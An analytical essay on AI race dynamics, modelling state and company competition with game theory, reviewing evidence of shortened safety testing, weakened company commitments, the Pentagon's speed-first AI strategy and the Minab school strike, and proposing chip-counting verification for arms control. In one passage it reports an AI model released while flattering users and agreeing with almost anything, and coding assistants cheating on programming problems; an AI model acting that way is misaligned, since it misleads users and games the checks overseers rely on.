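With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows what a country can expect when c is below or above the threshold.

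| Choices | Payoff if c = 8 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| Hasty, against a cautious rival | 74 | 62 |
| Cautious, against a hasty rival | 50 | 38 |
| Both hasty | 62 each | 50 each |

When c is 8, a country does better by being hasty whether its rival is cautious (74 instead of 70) or hasty (62 instead of 50). Both therefore choose haste and get 62, although both would have got 70 if they had both been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

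When c is 20, a country that abandons mutual caution lowers its payoff from 70 to 62, so it has no reason to do so. But if it expects its rival to be hasty, it still does better by being hasty too, with a payoff of 50 instead of 38. This is a coordination game with a good equilibrium, in which both countries are cautious, and a bad one, in which both are hasty. Which one they reach depends on what each country expects the other to do.

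Haste improves a country's prospects by 12 whatever its rival does, and it adds the shared loss, c, only if the rival is cautious. Caution is therefore the better choice if c times the probability that the rival is cautious is more than 12. If c is 20, a country has to be more than 60 percent sure that its rival will be cautious. That threshold rises to about 92 percent if c is 13 and falls to 30 percent if c is 40.

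Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on the numbers. If they disagree, a single optimistic government can start a race. For example, if Washington estimates c at 20 and Beijing estimates it at 8, Beijing will choose haste, and Washington will do the same if it knows this.

### What repetition adds

Governments can change course as AI develops. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can threaten to punish a rival who stops cooperating. The threat fails if they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so players have no reason to cooperate in it or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat can work.

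In RAND's repeated version of the game, each round passes without AGI with probability p, and the game ends when AGI arrives. Until then, the two countries earn returns, for instance from selling weaker AI. One strategy, called "grim trigger", is to stay cautious until the rival is hasty and then be hasty in every later round.

In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 8, suppose p is 0.9 and the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that turns hasty gets its 12-point advantage only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. If the rival responds after one round, the chance of that is 10 percent, so the advantage is worth only 1.2 points on average. Both countries are hasty from then on, which makes the shared cost of 8 certain. Haste was the best choice in the single game, but here it is a bad one, and it would still be bad if the rival took ten rounds to respond. If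 the rival took eleven, haste would be the better choice.

Slow progress toward AGI helps only if caution is roughly as profitable as haste in the meantime. In this example, AGI is nine interim rounds away on average. If mutual haste earned each country one extra point per round, each would gain an average of nine points before AGI, more than the shared loss of eight.

In a newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, full-speed racing is not an equilibrium, because the firm in front decides how far the technology goes and does better by waiting, even while its rival catches up.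 At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If these firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up. Armstrong and colleagues warn instead that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. When rivals can respond to each other, as real developers can, they can also use information to catch cheating.

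### Which game is the AI race?

People who favor racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the term. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement close to superintelligence would be unstable because breaking away would be too easy and too tempting. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other.

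Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a coordination game in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Besides the danger that a rival attacks the project, they point out that an AI powerful enough to bring a decisive military advantage could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would gain enough power to threaten democracy at home.

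In RAND's terms, the shared cost rises with the prize, which is a strong reply to anyone who says that the prize is too large for restraint. If c is a fixed fraction of A − B, the size of the prize doesn't affect whether mutual caution is stable. With x at 0.3, mutual caution is stable whenever the shared cost is more than a fifth of the first mover's advantage. Katzke and Futerman don't try to prove that superintelligence would bring such an advantage, so their argument is effective against people who already believe it would.

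*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk has to be. Suppose nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds alone wins W if it keeps control and suffers D if it doesn't. When the rival has stopped, building has a negative expected value once the probability of losing control exceeds

W / (W + |D|)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the break-even probability of disaster is 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint needs a probability of doom "well north of 50%", and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put that probability at 10 percent or more.

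The essay is right about the type of game but makes agreement sound easier than it is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state facing exactly a 10 percent chance of disaster would have to be certain that its rival had stopped before stopping too. At 20 percent, it would need to be about 44 percent sure. The nine-to-one ratio is also a matter of judgment. One reader replied that leaders who expect superintelligence to let them live almost forever might value winning much more highly.

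*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It works safely with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each side D. The winner takes everything. The two sides' expected payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state expects the same loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. With V = 100, π = 0.8, D = 500 and I = 10, the state expects to lose 30 if it leads and 100 if it follows, so it deploys. If D doubles, the expected losses rise to 130 and 200, and leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the range in which states knowingly deploy at a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 137.5, and doubling D raises the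 upper limit to 262.5.

The danger grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Reaching AGI first then seems to reduce expected harm by a tenth of D, or 50 points, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This exceeds the cost of deploying, so the state would go ahead even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both sides can believe they are more careful, but at least one must be wrong. On this account, a small AI disaster that made everyone more worried could speed up the race.

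The algebra is correct, but most of the result comes from leaving out the case in which both sides wait. The model compares only leading with following, and in the example waiting together would be worth 0 instead of −30 or −100. The same cancellation occurs in RAND's game, where haste against a hasty rival is 12 points better whether c is 8 or 20. Tan defends the choice by saying that RAND describes the moment before a race, while in this model the rival is already accelerating. That fairly describes a world without trust, but it assumes that the rival won't stop, which the other side of the debate disputes. Tan also accepts that a leader could safely wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far behind.

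So the disagreement is partly about numbers and partly about expectations. If hasty development carries a serious risk of catastrophe and governments believe this, the race is better described as a coordination game, though they may still fail to coordinate. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the modest claim that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, goes further and describes conditions in which self-interest would favor a moratorium.

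### Where the assumptions could fail

All of these models simplify, and a few of their assumptions do most of the work.

One assumption is that haste helps a country win, and the result is very sensitive to how much it helps. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 8, raising the cautious country's chance of being first from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the threshold to 6, which is below c, so mutual caution becomes stable. Abraham and colleagues note that haste could even backfire if small accidents turned the public against AI. Haste also matters less when one country is far ahead. If the leader's chance of being first is 90 percent when both are cautious and 95 percent when it alone is hasty, haste adds only 3 points to its expected payoff. The pressure to be hasty is greatest in a close race, and the race between American and Chinese models is fairly close.

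The models also assume that haste raises the shared risk, which is likely if safety research needs time. In RAND's model, the cost is the same whether one country is hasty or both are. If the second hasty country added more than 12 points to that cost, caution would be the better reply to haste. With c = 8, the race would then become a game of chicken, in which each country wants to be the only hasty one.

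Delay can also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of training stronger models from the danger of having a risky model in use. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn, but the world also spends more months with each risky model. If all the danger came from use and was the same at every level of capability, slowing down would increase the total risk. This result depends on Gan's very optimistic assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

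Treating each country as one player is probably a bigger mistake. The RAND model assumes that governments direct their companies, but American companies are also racing each other. In Gan's main example, three competing companies go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. Those figures start from another group's scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it. Part of the added risk comes from competition for the prize, and part from each company counting only its own share of the danger. If one company slows down on its own, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

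Dividing the industry among more companies can make this worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that doing so shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A cautious government would therefore have to restrain its own companies as well as reassure its rival. But if it could bind them all to one rule, fewer players would be racing.

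The assumption most at odds with the evidence is that second movers gain much less than first movers. If B rose from 40 to more than 60 in the example with c = 8, mutual caution would become stable. If the second mover did as well as the first, nobody would have a reason to hurry. The follower's share also matters in Tan's model. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears only if the follower gets about 48 percent of the prize.

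Followers in AI have caught up quickly so far, so A − B looks small for today's AI. It would be large if AI began to accelerate AI research faster than rivals could copy the results, and governments may act on that possibility long before anyone knows whether it will happen.

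## Evidence that hurry has reduced caution

Models of races predict that developers under pressure will cut corners, but showing that hurry reduced caution in a real case requires evidence that someone weakened a safeguard, that they did so because of competition, and that the danger grew as a result. Companies and armies also drop precautions to save money or because the precautions never worked, and removing an ineffective precaution doesn't increase the danger.

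### Shorter testing at AI companies

Before releasing a model, the leading companies let outside experts look for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage reported in 2025 that these testers typically got a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. The Decoder, a technology news site, also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

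Shorter testing isn't always worse, because companies can reuse and automate old tests, as OpenAI says it has done. Brundage accepts that this explains part of the change, but argues that if it explained all of it, companies would be catching more of the easily found problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything, and users caught Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding assistants cheating on programming problems. OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had felt that the GPT-4o version behaved slightly oddly, but that it had released the model anyway because its other tests and early users' ratings looked good.

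The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since newer models do more and so can go wrong in more ways, even if the testing is as good as before. Testing time clearly fell. Competition probably contributed, and Brundage knows the pressures at OpenAI because he used to work there. The risk added by the lost weeks of testing is much harder to estimate.

Brundage also counts weak computer security as corner-cutting. RAND experts found that the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers, even though those companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. This gap partly reflects their priorities, but the companies never had such protection, so they didn't weaken it.

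### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary safety framework that describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. Brundage points out that by 2025 all three had said they might relax their safeguards if others relaxed theirs.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the company had met them.

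Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company judges whether a model is safe enough to release partly by comparing it with other public models. Google reasons that its own model probably adds little risk if those models are as capable and have few safeguards.

That reasoning can be right for each company and still bad for everyone. Suppose three companies sell models that could help with the same cyberattack, and all three block such requests. The first company to remove its block does real harm, because attackers can now get help. After that, the other two protect hardly anybody by keeping theirs, since attackers will use the unprotected model, so it can be reasonable for them to remove their blocks too.

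In these clauses, the companies say that competition could lead them to lower their standards. They have weakened a promise, which isn't the same as switching off a safeguard. The clauses matter most as a warning about what could happen if one company did switch off a safeguard.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment it had made in its 2023 safety policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei an ultimatum over military uses of Claude the same day, but Anthropic's stated reasons for the change concern other AI developers and the lack of regulation.

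In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old policy:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests can't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
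- **Governments hadn't acted.** The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade them to regulate every developer. They turned toward competitiveness and growth instead.
- **Some precautions may be impossible for one company.** RAND's highest security level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND's researchers called it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

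A company with no rivals would still have had trouble with unclear thresholds and impossible security standards, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also makes an argument about competition. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time*, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

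Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable, highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, in which the leader takes more care when it is further ahead. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures.

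In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI compared Anthropic's old and new policies and found that the company hadn't lowered any existing protection. The old promise was also weaker than many people had thought, because a footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later broadened it.

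Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a famous promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies going ahead won't cause the same alarm. But the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. The new one requires a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering even some models the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, though they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

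Among the companies, this is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment, because Anthropic's policy gave competition as a reason for the change. There is no good evidence so far that the change made a released model more dangerous. Six weeks later, the company kept Mythos off the general market, which must have cost it a lot of sales. No rival had announced an equally capable model at that point, which made it easier for Anthropic to wait.

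### The Pentagon's case for speed

In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth is unusually frank about trading caution for speed. He tells the Department of War that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend, but Hegseth doesn't define the word and may also have meant agreement among the department's many offices.

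In his memo, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to sharing data, hiring and contracting. He tells officials to treat questions of risk "as if we were at war". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department's AI office must rank projects by speed and impact, and report how quickly they deploy new systems. Hegseth also orders measures of usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models. The memo doesn't require a count of accidents, though its classified annexes might.

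A few days later, Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas. According to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, he praised Elon Musk's method, which is to question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and "accelerate like hell".

The strategy is very good evidence of motive, because it describes military AI as a race and gives that as the reason for accepting more risk. But a power to waive tests doesn't prove that anybody has skipped an important one. Some requirements also deserve to go, because once one office has checked that a program is secure, a second gains little by spending months repeating the check. The strategy tells offices to accept each other's approvals more quickly, which could save time without adding much danger.

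#### Fewer independent testers

Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office in May 2025. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether major weapons work in realistic conditions before the military buys them in large numbers. Hegseth's order reduced its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

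The armed services still run their own tests, but a service that has spent years developing a weapon has a reason to want it to pass. With half the staff, the independent office can check less of their work, and if a weapon passes a test it should have failed, the problem may not show for years. Competition is a weaker explanation for this cut than for the AI strategy. Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and said the change would help get weapons to troops faster, but saving money was also a large part of the case.

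#### Rules on autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons depends heavily on testing. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. Senior officials must review most new weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human action. They must do this before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

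The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The secretary can also rewrite the directive and need only notify Congress. Under Hegseth's strategy, the AI office must bring existing AI policy into line with the push for speed. The directive's safeguards therefore depend on officials who have been ordered to move quickly and on a testing office that has lost half its staff.

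### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 120 of the dead were children.

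The school stood next to an Iranian military base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had gone up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By the time of the attack, watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, which ran the war.

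American intelligence analysts had noticed the change as early as 2019. They recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, according to an American news report that CCTV, China's state broadcaster, summarized in September. CCTV has an interest in embarrassing the United States, but The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes the same two failures, a missed note and unconnected systems. The warning may have been lost rather than ignored, because the people choosing targets may never have seen it.

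#### What AI had to do with it

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, unnamed officials told the *Times* that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. It noted that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while this site was fixed and had been on file for years.

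By September, Pentagon investigators were reportedly blaming overreliance on AI as well as bad intelligence and old images. According to CCTV's summary of the report, some people at Central Command had expected the Maven targeting system to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

These accounts are compatible. People had mislabeled the site and failed to correct the label, and the software could then have recommended the site because of it. If the staff trusted Maven to catch old data, they were relying on it to find the same kind of error that was in the data it had been given.

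Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). A spokesperson said the company wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If that is right, some officers were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That may well be true, but a person who approves a target from a bad file without checking it adds little protection.

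#### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon has published no findings from its probe of the Iran school strike. Some of its staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's investigation. Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, top officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*), citing Bloomberg. O'Connor wrote in *Newsweek* that it was still unpublished on November 26, more than three weeks after the vote.

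The public account therefore depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own office or blame another. Secondhand versions can exaggerate too. Erfan (2026) is headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the article lists AI as only one of several failures, which also include staffing cuts and a "gutted civilian-protection office".

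#### Was hurry the cause?

If the reports are right, the military had weakened safeguards before the strike by cutting the staff who worked to protect civilians and by relying on software for checks that people used to make. The lack of those checks may well have led to deaths. But there is no good evidence that a race with China was the reason for weakening the safeguards. The cuts were part of Hegseth's wider changes to the Pentagon, and commanders wanted speed to overwhelm Iran.

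The pace of the first day explains only part of what happened, because the building had been on file for years and could have been properly checked long before the war. No AI was involved in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps and databases. Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, published a similar argument that the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" way of choosing targets caused the Minab strike, whether or not AI was part of it. Faster software makes such a process more dangerous because it can present commanders with more old mistakes in a day.

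### A fatal short cut in 1960

The link between a military race, a short cut and deaths is much clearer in the Nedelin disaster. In 1960 the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles. These R-7s needed enormous launch pads and many hours of preparation. The new R-16 used fuels that could stay in the missile for longer, so crews could launch it sooner. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, was under pressure to fly one before November 7, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

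On October 23, engineers at the Baikonur launch site found a fuel leak and electrical faults in the first R-16, whose tanks were already full. The safe choice was to drain them before making repairs, but the fuels were toxic and corrosive, and a drained missile would have needed so much work that it would have missed the deadline. The officials in charge decided to repair it on the pad with the fuel still inside.

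Nedelin sat on a chair close to the missile the next day, and many people with no work to do there stayed nearby. About half an hour before the planned launch, an incorrect control setting started the second-stage engine, and its flame burned into the full tank below. The fire killed Nedelin and at least 70 others, and some estimates of the death toll exceed 120. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and kept the accident secret until 1989.

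Officials knowingly skipped a basic precaution to save time, and people died as a direct result. The arms race made the R-16 missile urgent, but the November 7 deadline for flying it came from Soviet politics, and rivalry among Soviet missile designers added to the pressure. The shortcut didn't save time, because the next R-16 didn't fly until February 1961.

An exploding rocket kills the people who took the risk, so the survivors have a strong incentive to be more careful. A company that releases a dangerous AI model may harm mostly strangers, perhaps months later, which would give it less incentive to learn from the mistake.

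### Reasons armed forces have to be careful

Faulty weapons can also kill people on the side that uses them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Commanders who remember such accidents have good reason to distrust a system that works only most of the time.

Ukraine's drone makers have kept people in charge of the final decision to strike, even though fighting for survival might push the country to accept unreliable AI. One of them told Air Force Times that automatic targeting would hit less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". According to 2024 Pentagon figures in the same story, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures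 are old for AI, and the newer system may do much better. The interviews with drone makers are stronger evidence that urgent competition can make people demand reliability, at least when they can see the failures firsthand.

Security agencies sometimes slow AI down too, much as the National Security Agency reportedly tried to slow cryptography research, though the agency disputes this. But they usually worry that an enemy will learn a secret, which gives them little reason to slow a system that is secret but unreliable.

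Commanders are also more likely to notice frequent failures than rare ones. An army would soon stop using a drone that missed its target every day, but a model that fails once in ten thousand uses, or only in a kind of crisis that no exercise has included, can seem reliable until it fails. The Pentagon now has fewer independent testers, whose job is to look for these rare failures.

#### Is it an arms race?

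Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong name for this competition. Scholars usually use the term when rivals push each other into unusually fast growth in military forces or spending. Scharre argued that AI didn't fit this definition because it made up less than 1 percent of the American defense budget and, unlike a battleship or a missile, is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses.

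Scharre warned that a military that fears falling behind may shorten testing and deploy systems before it understands how they fail, even if neither side is spending much. Each country could end up with less safe AI and no lasting advantage. He also worried that AI could speed up combat until people could no longer control it.

His spending figures are out of date, and Hegseth's strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race". But the distinction is still useful, because a country can skip a test without buying more weapons, so anyone who looks only for a jump in military budgets could miss the main risk.

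### Does regulation give away the lead?

Many officials say that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the ban was necessary to beat China, but it didn't become law.

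Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that it makes strategic sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and racing without those rules makes the country more secure.

Abiri thinks all three are false. He argues that leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Good rules can help companies by making their obligations clear, and research on environmental regulation has generally found only small effects on competitiveness. He also argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, including attacks that use its own companies' models. If its rivals also deregulate in response, everyone becomes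 less safe.

His argument about security is the strongest of the three, because a country that removes safeguards from its own models also removes them for anyone who steals or misuses those models. The comparison with environmental rules is weaker, because a car company can survive a few months' delay, whereas a few months is roughly the whole American lead in models. Short leads also support both sides, because speed brings little lasting advantage, but a modest delay could erase whatever advantage there is.

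How much a rule shrinks a country's lead in AI depends on whether it delays only releases or also development. Suppose a country is seven months ahead and requires one month of testing before each public release. If its companies can train the next model during the test, every release comes a month later and the lead settles at six months. But if they have to stop work during each test, and they make three models a year, they lose three months every year. If rivals kept up their own pace, the lead would be gone in a little over two years. So a government can require release tests and lose only a small, fixed part of its lead, while rules that stop training or research reduce the lead much more unless rivals accept them too.

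Accidents can also make a country lose its lead. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are normal in complicated, tightly connected systems. A country that handles them well could overtake one that took an early lead. The argument rests on scenarios, not measurements, and it assumes that the competition lasts long enough for the losses to add up. Someone who expects the first country to reach superintelligence to win everything would reject that assumption. For any less extreme kind of lead, a bad accident could easily delay a country more than the tests that would have prevented it.

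## How rivals could limit a race in a dual-use technology

A country that slows its AI research gives up part of its lead unless its rivals slow down too. Each country will want to check what the others are doing, which is unusually hard with AI.

### Why AI resists arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, trace the difficulty of limiting such a race to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely a country has built it into its economy and armed forces.

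Satellite photographs are enough to count bombers if bombers look nothing like airliners. If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. That is tolerable when the technology sits in a few isolated places, but when it is widespread, inspectors also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of look-alike versions and widespread use the "dead zone" for arms control.

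Nuclear energy stays out of the dead zone because it is confined to a few specialized plants. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or submarines, so governments can accept inspections.

Limits on AI would be hard to verify because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and because inspections could expose secrets. The same model can serve a supermarket or an army, so an inspector would have to find out how its developers trained it and what people use it for. A Chinese inspector who could confirm that the Maven targeting system obeyed some limit would also learn a lot about how American forces choose targets. An inspector at a company might see algorithms and training data that a competitor could copy.

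Governments can change how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space agencies kept using liquid-fueled rockets above ground because these could carry heavier loads. This made missiles much easier to tell from space rockets, although nobody did it to help arms control. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military and civilian technology harder to tell apart if governments do nothing. For instance, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could look like a cargo ship.

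### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think superintelligence is an exception. Building it would take the largest data centers, which are visible in satellite images that don't expose anyone's secrets, and no country's economy depends on it yet. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping their military AI out of the buildings where companies train the largest models. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement the satellite images. A state that fears the race would keep the agreement as long as it was fairly confident that its rival was doing the same, so the checks wouldn't have to be perfect.

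Large data centers are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye, for example, estimated a Chinese data center's computing power from the cooling equipment on its roofs. But inspectors could infer from a data center's size only how much training it could do, not what kind. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding assistants, and they can use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Inspectors could probably list the sites where superintelligence might be built, but many of those sites would belong to the ordinary AI industry. An agreement would therefore have to limit the most advanced commercial AI, which is already well integrated into the economy.

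Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that even the argument from size could weaken if developers learned to spread one training run across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms made huge data centers unnecessary.

### Counting chips

Compute accounting would track AI chips the way nuclear inspectors track uranium, so that inspectors notice if any go missing. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the EA Forum, argues that this is feasible because the chip industry is so concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the goal as assuring governments that nobody is secretly doing unsafe frontier training runs.

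A full system would have four steps:

1. Inspectors count the advanced chips that leave the few factories able to make them.
2. Owners register where each chip is and report when they sell or scrap it.
3. Inspectors check serial numbers at the registered sites, while satellites look for unregistered buildings with unusual power lines or cooling.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector could repeat a small part of it to see whether the result matched the snapshot.

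Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips at a site were secretly being used for a forbidden model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

A large training run is also hard to fit in a small building. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at typical utilization and draw roughly 45 megawatts.

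The accounts would start with a big gap, though. By SemiAnalysis's count, the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China could use over thirty times as much power as that run. Many are probably in data centers the Chinese government knows about, but foreign inspectors would at first have to take its word for that.

The threshold would also go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every six months as methods improve, an equally capable model would need only about 2,000 chips after two years. Inspectors would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, until it covered universities and ordinary businesses. Distillation adds to the problem because it can make small models more capable.

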